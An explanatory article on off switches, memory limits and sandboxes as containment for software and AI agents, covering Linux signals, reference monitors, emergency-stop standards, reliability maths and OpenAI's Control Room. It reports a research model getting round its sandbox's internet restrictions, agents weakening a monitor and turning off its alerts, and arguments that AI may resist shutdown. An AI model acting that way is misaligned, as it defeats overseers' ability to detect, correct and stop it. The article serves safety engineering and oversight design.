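# Off switches, memory limits and sandboxes as safeguards against powerful software

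## What it means for a program to grow and to be contained

Off switches, memory limits and sandboxes are safeguards that operators put around software whose behaviour they cannot fully predict. An off switch is any mechanism that lets a person or another system stop a program from outside. A memory limit caps the working memory that a program or group of programs may hold at one time. A sandbox is an environment that lets a program reach only listed files, devices, networks and services. Ordinary computers have long relied on all three, mostly to guard against mistakes. A web browser runs the code of a web page in a sandbox, and a phone shuts down an app that takes too much memory. Writers on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) have proposed the same measures for systems that might act against their operators. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of that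 field, treats confinement and switch-off mechanisms as the two main ways to keep an AI system under control, and adds that nobody yet knows whether the problem of controlling such systems can be solved.

All three measures serve containment, which means keeping a program's effects within limits its operator sets. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) uses "confinement" only for restrictions inside the AI system, and "containment" for both these and measures in the outside world. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) uses the two words interchangeably. Computer scientists also use Butler Lampson's term "confinement problem" for the narrower task of stopping a program from leaking the information it handles.

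### Programs, processes and the kernel

A program on a disk is an inactive file of instructions. When someone starts it, the operating system copies the instructions into memory (the fast working storage that empties when the power goes off), sets aside more memory for the program's data, and has the processor start running them. A process is a running program together with the memory and permissions the operating system has given it. One program can run as many processes at once.

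The kernel is the core of the operating system. It allocates memory and processor time and can end any process. The processor supports this control by having an ordinary state and a privileged one. Processes run in the ordinary state, where the hardware blocks any instruction that would access another process's memory or control a disk directly. A process that needs a file must therefore request it from the kernel through a system call, which the kernel can allow or deny. *Access Control Fundamentals*, a textbook chapter, describes this arrangement as subjects (users, processes) requesting operations (read, write) on objects (files, network connections). Because a process can affect almost nothing outside itself without system calls, it can be controlled from outside.

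### What an AI agent consists of

An AI model also fits this description, but it has several parts. Its weights, which store what it has learned, are a file of numbers that anyone with access can copy. An inference engine is the software that runs the weights to produce output, which for a language model is text. Text alone changes nothing in the world. An agent is a model connected to tools, so that its output causes actions such as running code or sending requests. The programmer Simon Willison's definition is "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", where LLM stands for large language model.

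*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) follows one request through such a loop. A user asks the agent to put next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The surrounding code, called the runtime in the paper, combines the chat history, stored facts such as the user's location, and descriptions of the available tools into one long text. Given this text, the model outputs a request to call the weather service. The runtime parses the request, makes the call, appends the result to the text and runs the model again. This time the model outputs a request to call the spreadsheet tool. The loop ends when the model signals completion or the runtime reaches a maximum number of steps.

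The model can access files only through the runtime, which makes ordinary system calls that the kernel can deny, as it can for any process. The model and the runtime can also be on different machines. With many personal agents, the runtime is on the user's computer and sends text to a model in a company's data centre, so ending the runtime's process there doesn't stop the model from running for other users.

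### Four senses of growth

People who worry that a program will "grow" may mean that it will use more memory, copy itself, gain access to more systems, or become more capable. One kind of growth can happen without the others. A badly written photo editor may fill a computer's memory without becoming more capable, and a worm, which is a program that copies itself across a network, may be only a few hundred bytes long.

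| Sense of growth | Off switch | Memory limit | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| More memory | Ends the process and frees its memory | The direct remedy | No effect unless it includes a memory limit |
| More copies | Stops only the copies it reaches | Restricts copies that share one limit on one machine | Blocks copying to places off the list |
| Access to more systems | Ends further use, undoes nothing | No effect | The direct remedy |
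| More capability | Helps only if somebody notices in time | Partial and indirect | Can block new tools and data |

None of the three safeguards covers every sense of growth, and all three handle growth in capability worst. One example is OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025. According to Pirch and colleagues, it can extend itself by installing "skills" from a public marketplace or by changing its own code. A skill is largely a written description of how to combine tools. Installing one may give the agent a new ability while adding almost nothing to the memory in use and starting no new copy.

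One reason to expect all four kinds of growth together is the "basic AI drives" thesis, on which Babcock and colleagues rely. It holds that an advanced AI with almost any goal will develop subgoals such as self-defence, self-improvement, self-replication and the acquisition of resources. Extra memory, copies, access and ability are all useful for a great many goals. The thesis is a conjecture about systems that did not exist when they wrote, and they concede that it may be false. They suggest that even then it can serve as a kind of upper bound on the difficulty of containment.

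### The enforcer must lie outside the program's reach

An application's own Quit button often stops working when the application freezes, because the button is part of the frozen process. Any safeguard that depends on the program it is supposed to restrain has the same weakness. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the United States Air Force, gives the standard account of what an independent safeguard needs. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and write their own programs on it, and any of those people might be hostile.

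Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to another program, data or a device against a list of what that program may do. One can picture the list as a table with a row for each subject *s* and a column for each object *o*. The cell *A*(*s*, *o*) holds the permitted operations, and a request by *s* to perform operation *x* on *o* goes through only if *x* is in that cell. The report set three conditions on the hardware and software that do the checking.

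- It must always be invoked. Any code that escapes the check becomes part of the security apparatus, and someone must then verify that code too.
- It must be tamper-proof, since a program that can alter the check can grant itself anything.
- It must be small enough to verify completely. Otherwise nobody can know that the other conditions hold.

Anderson then applied the conditions to a commercial system of the day, the HIS 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system. A hardware register kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Even if the operating system itself were counted as the checking mechanism, its 200,000 or 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify. Testers had also broken in several times already, which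 showed that the system was not safe from tampering.

Engineers now use the term "trusted computing base" for everything that must work correctly for a safeguard to hold, and the condition about size requires that base to be small. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), which gives the details behind Anderson's plan, describes the checking mechanism as a device for the "containment of programs in execution". An off switch, a memory limit and a sandbox are all such devices, so the same conditions apply to them. They also depend on the same assumptions, including that the hardware works and that someone guards the room.

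Current agents are often poorly contained. Pirch and colleagues tested four popular ones and found that in every case the code deciding which files the agent may open ran at the same privilege level as the code handling its input. An attacker who subverts the input handling therefore has the same privileges as the code that restricts file access. The agents also carry written security instructions for the model, but these are just text that later text can override. Babcock and colleagues point out that a program with full control of its hardware could remove a monitor meant to shut the system down when it behaves dangerously. They therefore want boundaries inside the container that keep the program from disabling the monitor, and preferably from learning what it detects.

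### Three kinds of program

How well a safeguard has to work depends on what it must contain. A faulty program may accidentally overwrite the wrong file or request memory in an endless loop, but nothing steers it towards the gaps in its container. Anderson observed that designers of his time built controls to contain accidents or errors because they had never imagined anybody attacking the controls.

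A malicious program is written to do harm. Its author first studies the container for weaknesses, then writes the program to exploit them. The second volume of Anderson's study lists some of the methods: nonsense parameters, commands out of sequence, and interruptions at moments the designers did not foresee.

A program that searches for ways to reach a goal can find one its author didn't intend, even if the author means well and the code contains no errors. For example, a program given the task of making a set of software tests pass could delete the tests. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) uses computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a machine that has to fetch coffee. The machine can't fetch coffee when it is off, so disabling its off switch helps it reach its goal, even though nobody programmed that step.

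One running system can belong to all three kinds. OpenClaw, for example, had accumulated more than 100 catalogued vulnerabilities by May 2026, and the scanning service VirusTotal had reported hundreds of malicious skills for agents like it. A model at its centre chooses actions in pursuit of a goal.

### Reliability as a probability

A usable claim about a safeguard's reliability gives the probability that it fails under stated conditions: the kind of program, its abilities, the configuration, the length of time, and what counts as a failure. Without these, "sandboxes are reliable" is too vague to be true or false. If a safeguard fails in any single run with probability *p*, the chance of at least one failure in *n* independent runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is one in 10,000, the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 runs is about 63%. The same formula can be used to estimate *p* from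 tests. If *n* independent runs pass without a failure, we can be 95% confident that *p* is below roughly 3/*n*, which is about 0.3% for a thousand runs.

This is sound practice for faulty programs, provided that future runs resemble the tested ones, but it fails against a malicious program. Random errors might hit a particular gap once in a billion runs, while an attacker who knows about it can hit it every time. Such gaps are common. Babcock and colleagues searched a public vulnerability database in 2017 and found that critical flaws had been discovered within the previous two years in every major sandboxing and virtualization product they looked at. If a program searches for gaps, *p* depends on how well it searches, and if it can learn from failed attempts, those attempts are not independent. Testing this year's model therefore provides rather little evidence about next year's.

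Hiring people to break into a system and seeing them fail doesn't tell us much about its security. Anderson wrote that after an unsuccessful attempt, one can say only that "the security state of the system is unknown", and added that he knew of no such team that had yet failed. A reliability figure for one kind of program should never be used for another, but people constantly do this, usually by pointing out that the safeguard has worked for years.

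### Bostrom's list

The AI form of the question owes much to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) how the makers of a machine far more intelligent than themselves could keep it from doing harm. He divided the possible answers into motivation selection, which shapes what the system aims at, and capability control, which limits what it can do. *Superintelligence Safety* (Kaindl and Ferdigg, 2019) reproduces his summary of the four methods of capability control.

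*Boxing* lets the system affect the outside world only through a restricted channel that its operators have approved in advance. The barrier may be physical or may restrict information; an account of the chapter published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, gives the extreme case of a machine that can answer only yes or no. *Incentive methods* place the system in an environment where it benefits from cooperating. In Bostrom's most detailed version, the system receives secret numerical tokens that it values for their own sake. The first is worth 99% of all the value it could ever obtain, the next is worth 99% of the remainder, and so on, so the system soon has little left to gain from a long and risky plot. *Stunting* limits the system's cognitive abilities, for instance through slow hardware or less memory. *Tripwires* are tests, possibly run without the system's knowledge, that trigger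 a shutdown on signs of danger, such as an attempt to breach the box, a sudden gain in some skill, or a change in how the system represents its own goals.

A sandbox is a form of boxing, a memory limit is a rather blunt form of stunting, and a tripwire is an off switch with a detector attached. None of the three safeguards corresponds to incentives, which work through the system's own choices and so would have no effect on a photo editor.

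Kaindl and Ferdigg, who study how engineers write specifications, think that existing methods will most likely be enough to state capability controls as requirements, but that motivation selection will be much harder to state. This is an advantage of capability controls, although meeting a requirement takes much more than writing it down. Babcock and colleagues regard containment as a tool for testing AI systems while researchers work on better protections, not as a permanent solution.

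Others have found the worry overdone. *Superintelligence 13*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, quotes the reviewer Brian Clegg, who felt that Bostrom had given too little thought to pulling the plug by hand, if necessary by shutting down the power station. Conitzer gives the usual reply that the system may already be able to prevent its own shutdown by the time anyone recognises the danger. Shutting down the power station would stop a program that runs only on machines supplied by that station, provided somebody decides to do it in time.

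## How an off switch stops a program on one machine

Pulling the plug is the bluntest of several ways to stop a program on a single computer. Operators normally start by sending the program a request to stop, which it can handle in its own way, and force it to stop only if it keeps running.

### From a request to a power cut

On Linux, which most servers run, people and programs stop a process by sending it a signal, a numbered message that the kernel delivers. The usual one is SIGTERM, short for "terminate". It ends the process by default, but according to the Linux manual page *signal(7)*, the process can instead ignore it or run a handler, a function its programmer wrote to respond to it. A good handler saves the user's work, closes network connections and exits, but a handler can leave the process running. The process can also block the signal, which then waits until the process unblocks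 it. A new process inherits its parent's ignored and blocked signals, and keeps them even after it loads a different program. A harmless text editor may therefore ignore SIGTERM only because the program that started it did.

No process can catch, block or ignore SIGKILL, the forced version, because the kernel ends the process without running any more of its code. The same is true of SIGSTOP, which freezes a process until another signal wakes it. Against an ordinary process, a forced kill therefore meets Anderson's condition that a safeguard be tamper-proof, as long as the kernel is sound. A forced kill can still be slow. Tuteworld's *Linux Signals*, a tutorial, describes processes stuck in "uninterruptible sleep", typically waiting inside the kernel for a disk that doesn't respond. The kernel acts on signals only when a process returns from kernel code to its own code, so the kill has to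 wait until then.

On most Linux servers, a program called systemd starts and stops long-running services. According to its manual page, *systemd.kill(5)*, it stops a service by sending SIGTERM, followed immediately by a signal that wakes any frozen process so that it can shut down cleanly. After a set delay, it sends SIGKILL to any process still running. An administrator can change each step and even turn off the final SIGKILL, in which case a process that ignores SIGTERM can keep running.

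Cutting the power stops a program without any help from the program or the kernel, provided that the switch really disconnects it. A short press of a PC's power button usually just signals the operating system to shut down, while holding the button for several seconds forces the machine off. Unplugging a computer may not cut its power either, because laptops have batteries and many servers have backup supplies. Factory engineers have long dealt with the same problem. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires a means of isolating a machine from all its energy sources and of safely draining any energy left in its circuits. Under the regulation, unplugging a machine is enough to isolate it only if the operator can check from every accessible point that the plug is still out, because somebody else might put it back in.

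### What a stop leaves behind

Ending a process doesn't undo what it has already done, and some of what it set in motion may carry on without it.

| What may remain | After a polite request | After a forced kill | After a power cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child processes | Depends on the program's handler | May keep running | None on that machine |
| Scheduled jobs | Still scheduled | Still scheduled | Run once the machine is on again |
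| Automatic restart | Possible | Possible | Possible when power returns |
| Half-written data | The program can finish writing | Files may be incomplete | Files may be incomplete, and recent writes may be lost |
| Instructions already sent | Still in effect | Still in effect | Still in effect |

Killing a process on Linux doesn't automatically kill its children, the processes it has started. The service manager systemd therefore keeps all the processes of a service in one control group and by default ends the whole group. It can also be set to kill only the main process, but *systemd.kill(5)* advises against this because the other processes can escape systemd's control and keep running while the service counts as stopped.

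People are often surprised when a program they have killed starts again. Administrators commonly set up a supervisor, such as systemd, to restart any service that crashes. The supervisor may treat a process killed by hand as a crash and start a replacement within a second. To keep the service off, the person has to stop it through the supervisor. Scheduled jobs likewise have to be stopped through the separate program that starts them from a stored timetable.

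A switch on one machine cannot recall an instruction that the machine has already sent. An opinion article in Gulf News gives the example of an AI agent that sends a payment order to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the order, so staff have to find out whether the payment is pending or complete and whether anyone can still halt it. The article also cites August 2026 guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which says that stopping an agent's own processes may not be enough and that operators may have to cut its network access and its link to the computers running its model.

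### Watchdogs and dead-man's switches

A watchdog timer can stop a program without anyone noticing trouble, unlike the stops described so far. The program must send a short "still working" message at regular intervals, and each message resets a countdown. If the countdown reaches zero, the watchdog stops or restarts the program. A shorter countdown catches a frozen program sooner but will sometimes stop one that is merely busy. When a systemd watchdog expires, systemd sends the service the SIGABRT signal by default. A program can catch SIGABRT, so a forced kill is still needed as a backup. Some computers have a watchdog circuit separate from the processor, which can reset the machine even when the kernel has frozen.

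Watchdogs are good at catching programs that hang, but they are nearly useless against a program that does harm while sending its signals on time, because a watchdog only checks whether those signals arrive.

With a dead-man's switch, the signal comes from a person. The Machinery Regulation requires one on self-propelled rail machinery for underground work, in the form of an enabling device that stops the movement if the driver is no longer in control. The software equivalent is a permission that expires every hour unless an operator renews it. This fails if the program can renew the permission itself, just as a driver's pedal fails if someone weighs it down.

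A dead-man's switch is fail-closed, meaning that the program stops when the safeguard itself breaks. The program runs only while it keeps receiving permission, so if the operator sends permission over a network cable and the cable snaps, the program stops. A program that runs until it receives a stop message is fail-open, because the same break would leave it running indefinitely. The Machinery Regulation applies the fail-closed rule to the movable guards around dangerous machinery, so a machine must stop or be prevented from starting if any component of a guard is missing or fails.

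Fail-closed designs cause more false stops. *PDS method* (Lundteigen, 2007), a lecture on a Norwegian technique for assessing safety systems, counts the production lost to false alarms alongside the chance that the safety function is unavailable. Frequent false alarms also tempt people to bypass the device, which removes its protection. Sometimes fail-open is the right choice. An electrically locked fire exit should unlock when the power fails, since letting people escape matters more than keeping intruders out.

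### What industry requires of an emergency stop

ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), is the international standard for emergency stops on machinery. It requires that a single human action trigger the stop, that the stop be available at all times, and that it override every other function. The machine must stay stopped until someone deliberately resets the device, and the reset must not restart the machine. A software supervisor that restarts a killed process within a second would fail the requirement to stay stopped until a deliberate reset.

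European regulators require an emergency stop to be available at all times. In *Emergency Stop Devices* (2015), a European Commission working group ruled that a flap stop can't serve as one. A flap stop is a hinged yellow flap that covers a machine's ordinary start and stop buttons. Hitting the red button on the flap presses the stop button underneath, but somebody can leave the flap open, so the device isn't always ready.

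ISO also requires that people be able to press the button without first having to think about the consequences. Few software operators could meet this requirement. An engineer who suspects that a program is misbehaving may hesitate to stop it if the same server also handles a hospital's appointments. This hesitation counts toward the switch's failure rate even when the button works.

How the machine comes to rest is the subject of another standard, IEC 60204-1, which defines three stop categories. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, from a maker of robot arms, describes them as follows:

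- Category 0 removes the power at once.
- Category 1 brings the robot to a controlled halt and then removes the power.
- Category 2 brings it to a controlled halt and leaves the power on.

According to *Stop Category*, by the industrial sensor maker wenglor, operators may use categories 0 and 1 in an emergency but not category 2. Software stops correspond quite closely to these categories. SIGKILL and a power cut resemble category 0, and SIGTERM followed by SIGKILL resembles category 1. SIGSTOP resembles category 2 because the frozen process stays in memory and a single signal can resume it. Under the industrial rule, freezing a dangerous program would not count as an emergency stop, although it helps investigators examine the program's memory.

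Category 1 exists because an abrupt stop can itself be dangerous. A motor can't brake without power, so a heavy spindle keeps turning for a while. Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, a help page for the company's drives, tells people to stay out of the machine's zone until the machine has coasted to a stop. A magnetic chuck that needs a steady current to hold a metal workpiece would drop it when the power is cut. ISO therefore notes that such chucks, and braking devices, may have to keep running during an emergency stop. The standard exempts machines whose risk an emergency stop would not reduce.

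Stopping a program can be dangerous when equipment depends on it. A program that regulates the cooling of a chemical reactor may be the only thing keeping the reactor safe, and killing it also stops the cooling. The remedy is to give the equipment a safe state that it reaches without the program, such as a valve that a spring opens when the control signal disappears. The operator can then kill the program without hesitation. If the equipment has no such state, the operator must choose between the danger of stopping the program and the danger of letting it run, and someone should have worked out in advance which is worse.

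ISO describes the emergency stop as a complement to other safeguards and forbids using it as a substitute for them. The Machinery Regulation has the same rule. Unlike a guard that keeps hands away from a blade, a stop button depends on someone reaching it in time.

### How often a switch fails when someone needs it

Some faults are obvious immediately, but a valve that has rusted open looks like a working open valve until somebody tries to close it. The standard measure for safeguards with hidden faults like this is the average probability of failure on demand. According to a lecture note from NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, the name is slightly misleading, because the quantity is the chance that the safeguard is broken at a given moment, whether or not anyone needs it then.

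Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, derive the average probability that an off switch fails when needed from the rate λ at which hidden failures occur and the interval τ between tests. If λ is constant, a switch that worked at its last test has failed by time *t* after that test with probability 1 − e^(−λ*t*), which is close to λ*t* when λ*t* is small. This probability rises steadily from zero just after one test to about λτ just before the next, so its average is about λτ/2.

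A switch with a hidden failure rate of λ = 0.02 a year fails, on average, once in fifty years. If it is tested yearly, its average probability of failure on demand is 0.02 × 1/2 = 0.01. If it is tested monthly, the probability is 0.02 × (1/12)/2, or about 0.0008. Monthly testing therefore cuts the probability of failure by a factor of twelve, and it usually costs far less than a better switch.

Such a low λ is hard to measure. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that a component with a rate close to this one would pass about 56 yearly tests before its first failure, so the owner of one switch will probably never see it fail a test. Reliable values of λ come from records covering hundreds or thousands of similar devices. Such records exist for valves and gas detectors but not for a new program's stop procedure.

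Adding a second switch, either of which can stop the program, ought to help a great deal. Both have failed by time *t* with probability (λ*t*)², and the average over the interval is (λτ)²/3. With yearly tests this gives 0.00013, which is 75 times better than one switch. (Multiplying the two averages would give 0.0001, which is too low. Both switches are most likely to be broken at the same time, just before their shared test.)

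This result assumes that the switches fail independently, but real ones often don't. The same flood can ruin both, or the same technician can wire both wrongly. Engineers call this common-cause failure and use β for the fraction of failures that are shared. The shared part behaves like a single switch with failure rate βλ, so it adds βλτ/2. If β is 10%, this is 0.1 × 0.02 × 1/2 = 0.001, several times the independent part. The total is about 0.0011, so the second switch reduces the chance of failure by a factor of nine instead of 75. In this model, adding ten more switches of the same kind would not bring the total below 0.001.

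A β of 10% is, if anything, optimistic. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem et al., 2015) reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and sorted the failures into independent and shared. Hauge and colleagues suggest values of β from 11% for pressure safety valves to 20% for fire dampers, where an earlier industry handbook gave 5% to 7%. The results varied widely between installations, and some installations had no shared failures for certain types of equipment. The study concludes that earlier predictions for duplicated safety systems may have been too optimistic.

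SIGTERM and SIGKILL can fail together because both need a working kernel, and often the same service manager and remote connection. A hand-operated circuit breaker needs none of these, so it adds much more protection than a third kind of signal would. The signals and the breaker may still all depend on one person noticing the problem.

The calculation should include that person, or the detector that does the same job. A safety system usually consists of a sensor, a unit that decides and a device that acts, and it fails if any of them fails. When the probabilities of failure are small and independent, Lundteigen and Rausand add them. Suppose the kill mechanism fails once in a thousand demands, but the monitor misses one dangerous event in ten. The system then fails about one time in ten, and a better kill mechanism would make almost no difference.

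Repairs also affect the probability that a stop system fails. Lundteigen and Rausand consider a pair of devices that is tested yearly and takes a month to repair. If the plant keeps running while both devices are disconnected for the repair, the repair time contributes 0.00146 to the probability of failure, compared with 0.000026 from hidden faults. Shutting down the plant for the repair removes that contribution. Disabling an agent's stop system for maintenance while the agent keeps working is the same mistake as running the plant during the repair.

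### Where the formulas stop applying

These calculations assume that failures occur at random and at a constant rate, and that a device is as good as new after each test. These assumptions fit rust and worn contacts fairly well but not programming errors, because software doesn't wear out. A stop procedure that omits child processes will leave them running every time, and two servers running the same faulty procedure will both fail this way, so their β is close to 100%.

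A test may also miss the fault. Lundteigen's lecture on the PDS method adds a separate term for failures that testing doesn't reveal. For software, this term can easily be the largest. Testing the off switch every month on an idle program shows little about whether the switch works when the program has started two hundred processes and the machine is out of memory.

A program that acts on the switch breaks the assumptions more thoroughly. The average λτ/2 assumes that the switch's failures are unrelated to when it is needed. Frequent tests help under that assumption, because a switch that worked last week very probably works today. But if a program disables the switch just before doing something its operator would want to stop, the switch fails when it is needed, and last week's successful test is no evidence that it will work. This can happen without malice, for example when a badly written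 clean-up script deletes the monitoring software and then the customer records.

Adding a second switch has the same weakness. The probability that both switches fail is the probability that the first fails times the probability that the second fails *given that the first has*. That second probability may be small if the cause is rust, but it may be close to one if a program has found and disabled the first switch in pursuit of some goal, because whatever led it to the first switch also leads it to the second.

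The Machinery Regulation partly covers such cases. Control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties", and neither operators nor the machine itself may alter safety settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. These are design requirements, and no value of λ can show whether a design meets them. The program cannot reach a hand-operated breaker that has no data connection. The breaker's failures again come mostly from wear and corrosion, so λτ/2 is a fair estimate of how often it will fail when used.

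## Stopping an AI model in a data centre

The company running an AI model in a data centre can stop it by preventing its inference engines from producing more output. Without that output, an agent using the model can't request another tool or choose a new action. A circuit breaker is a poor way to stop one model, because it would cut off every other job on the same circuit, and a popular model runs as many copies on many machines, often in several buildings.

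### Detection, decision and action

Stopping a model takes three stages. First a person or a monitoring program detects a problem, then someone decides whether to stop the model, and finally some mechanism stops it. If the stages take *d*, *c* and *a* minutes, the model keeps running for *T* = *d* + *c* + *a* minutes after it first goes wrong. If it does harm at a steady rate of *h* per minute, the total harm is *hT*. Saving a minute therefore prevents the same amount of harm in any stage, but the longest stage usually has the most minutes to save.

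Agents can do a lot in a short time. An agent that acts every five seconds takes 7 actions in 35 seconds and 720 in an hour, and a thousand of them running in parallel take 7,000 in 35 seconds. Some kinds of harm also accelerate. If a program spreads between machines and the number of affected machines doubles every ten minutes, cutting *T* from sixty minutes to fifty halves the number affected.

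A faster stop may not help when the damage comes in a single step. According to DonanımHaber, a Turkish technology site, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had uploaded 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users to image-hosting sites. Stopping the agents would not have removed the images they had already uploaded. The company said that most were now offline and that it had contacted the sites about the rest.

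### How OpenAI's Control Room works

On 9 November 2026, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central service for stopping research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how the service interacts with the job's own code and with the inference engine that runs the model.

1. Researchers must link any job that involves an agent to an approved safety case, which is a documented argument that the job is safe enough to run.
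2. When a researcher starts the job, its code requests a unique job ID from Control Room.
3. Whenever the job needs output from the model, it sends the ID to the inference engine, which checks with Control Room that the job still has authorisation.
4. If a monitoring system decides that the job should stop, it sends Control Room a termination request containing the ID.
5. Control Room records the job as terminated and denies its later requests, so the model produces no further output for it.

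The stop works even if the job's code ignores it, because the check happens in the inference engine. OpenAI put the check there because research code is decentralised and changes often, whereas requests to models pass through a few uniform code paths. Having fewer paths makes it easier to meet Anderson's condition that a safeguard always be invoked, but the switch would be unable to stop jobs on any engine that skipped the check. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian news report, adds that OpenAI continually looks for models running outside the system.

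OpenAI says a job can continue to make progress for at most 35 seconds after Control Room receives an instruction to stop it. The delay comes from caching. There are too many requests for output for the central service to check each one without being overloaded, so a caching layer stores authorisations and reuses them for a short time. A terminated job can continue until its stored authorisation expires.

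The typical delay may be close to the maximum for large jobs. Suppose each stored authorisation lasts 35 seconds and stop instructions arrive at random moments. A job using one stored authorisation would continue for 17.5 seconds on average. A job using ten, each renewed independently, would stop completely only when the last one expired, after about 32 seconds on average (35 × 10/11). OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

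Control Room is fail-closed, so if a fault or an attack makes it unavailable, the inference engines deny all requests until it returns. The Insider reported that this already applied to research on OpenAI's most advanced models and would extend to other research within days.

A drawback of this design is that a fault in one service can halt research across the company. Central components do fail. On 11 December 2024, a change meant to improve monitoring of OpenAI's own computers made all its services slow or unavailable for more than four hours, according to OpenAI's account of the outage. Losing a few hours of research on a potentially dangerous model is probably acceptable, but the same rule would be harder to justify for a service that hospitals use. Control Room covers only research, and OpenAI says it already has other systems for taking down the models it offers to customers.

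### What keeps running after the model stops

Blocking a job from getting more output stops the model, but not necessarily the code around it. Scripts that an agent has started can carry on without the model, so an operator still needs the process-level stops described earlier and may also have to cut the network connection, as the British guidance of August 2026 advises. Training code may also keep running and occupying its processors and memory.

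Control Room has no effect on a copy of the weights on someone else's machine, because that machine's inference engine would never check with it. It also cannot prevent a model from trying something dangerous, as NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* points out.

The 35-second maximum is OpenAI's own figure. It covers only *a*, the last of the three stages, because timing starts when Control Room receives the instruction.

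### The training run of 20 September 2026

An incident at OpenAI seven weeks before the announcement shows how long the other stages can take. On 20 September 2026, an internal research model got around the internet restrictions of its training environment and contacted an outside chatbot. According to DonanımHaber, citing OpenAI's report, the model received its first outside answer at 09:50, the monitoring system raised a highest-priority alert at 10:02, a human reviewer acknowledged it at 10:05, and staff manually ended the run at 12:34.

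| Interval | Stage | Minutes | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:50 to 10:02 | Detection | 12 | 7% |
| 10:02 to 10:05 | Waiting for a reviewer | 3 | 2% |
| 10:05 to 12:34 | Decision and action | 149 | 91% |

The run continued for 164 minutes after the first contact, including 149 minutes after a person had seen the alert. The reported times don't show how much of those 149 minutes staff spent deciding to stop the run and how much they spent stopping it. Staff had expected the run to stop automatically. When it didn't, there was "confusion around whether it should have been stopped", according to OpenAI, quoted by NDTV. The failure of the automatic stop therefore also delayed the decision, perhaps because people took the continuing run as a sign that nothing serious was wrong.

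The benefit of a 35-second stop would have depended on when a person or program triggered it. If the monitoring system had triggered it with the alert, the run would have ended by about 10:03, some 13 minutes after the first contact. If the reviewer had triggered it when acknowledging the alert, it would have ended by about 10:06. If staff had still taken until 12:34 to decide, the faster mechanism would have saved almost no time.

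OpenAI had adopted a rule for this kind of doubt in August. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, a flagged process must halt immediately if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, this run would have had to stop by 10:32, about two hours before it did. Such a deadline is useful because it settles in advance what happens when people can't agree, but something has to enforce it.

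The direct harm seems to have been small. The model sent the chatbot 18 more questions, failed to complete its research task and told the user so. It could have done far more harm in those 164 minutes if it had been attacking other companies' computers.

Detection took only 12 minutes this time, but it had been less reliable before. When OpenAI reviewed earlier runs, it found other attempts to reach the internet, and in some cases the monitoring system had treated the reply as evidence that the model had no access. A separate detector for unusual network activity didn't cover the environment in which the September run took place. OpenAI has since added detectors and begun testing the whole chain of alerts, which needs regular tests for the same reason that an off switch does.

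### When agents weaken the monitor

A month after the September incident, OpenAI disclosed a more troubling detection failure. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that agents working on two internal coding tasks had weakened a system meant to flag misbehaviour by AI models and turned off some of its alerts. OpenAI listed no outside parties as affected. It was still assessing whether its models have a wider tendency to avoid monitoring, and said it did not "yet have a satisfying explanation" for the agents' actions.

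Two tasks are too few to show how often this happens, and the cases don't establish that the agents wanted to escape oversight. The effect on safety is the same whatever the cause. If nobody detects a problem, *d* has no upper limit, so cutting the final stage from 35 seconds to zero makes no difference.

Control Room's fail-closed rule denies requests when Control Room itself is unavailable, but it doesn't protect against a disabled monitor, which sends no termination requests, just like a working monitor that has found nothing wrong. A dead-man's switch could help. The monitor would have to confirm every few seconds that it was checking a job, and the job would lose its authorisation if the confirmations stopped.

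This would catch a monitor that an agent had turned off, but not one it had made less sensitive, which could still send confirmations. To find that fault, staff would need to feed the monitor staged examples of misbehaviour and see whether the alerts arrive. It would be better still to keep the monitor's code and settings where the agent can't change them, as Anderson's tamper-proof condition requires, but that is awkward when the agent's job is to write code for the company that built the monitor.

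### Who may order a stop

The confusion on 20 September suggests that OpenAI had not made clear in advance what evidence was enough to end a run. If a reviewer must find a manager, who must then consult the researchers, every stop takes minutes longer, but letting reviewers stop any job on suspicion will sometimes ruin days of work. How easy it is to undo a stop therefore matters a lot.

When a stop is easy to undo, the company can let a program stop the model first and have a person decide afterwards whether to resume. OpenAI describes a monitor for agents on long tasks that looks for signs of a model bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. Because the agent is idle while the user decides, the time in which it can do harm falls from *d* + *c* + *a* to *d* + *a*. The user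 still decides whether to resume, but may want the task finished and may not recognise the danger.

Larger stops generally need more senior approval. In a statement on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) reported that its board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a model's release until the company had resolved any safety concerns. A committee can handle a release that staff have planned for months, but it can't meet quickly enough to end a training run that has just contacted the outside world, so it has to give someone the authority to do that beforehand.

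A calculation shows how certain that person should be. Let *p* be the probability that the alarm is real, *H* the harm that a stop would then prevent, and *C* the cost of stopping. The expected benefit of a stop is *pH*, so stopping is worthwhile when *p* is greater than *C*/*H*. If a stop costs $10,000 and would prevent $1 million of harm in a real incident, the threshold is 1%, and waiting until the alarm is more likely true than false would be a serious mistake.

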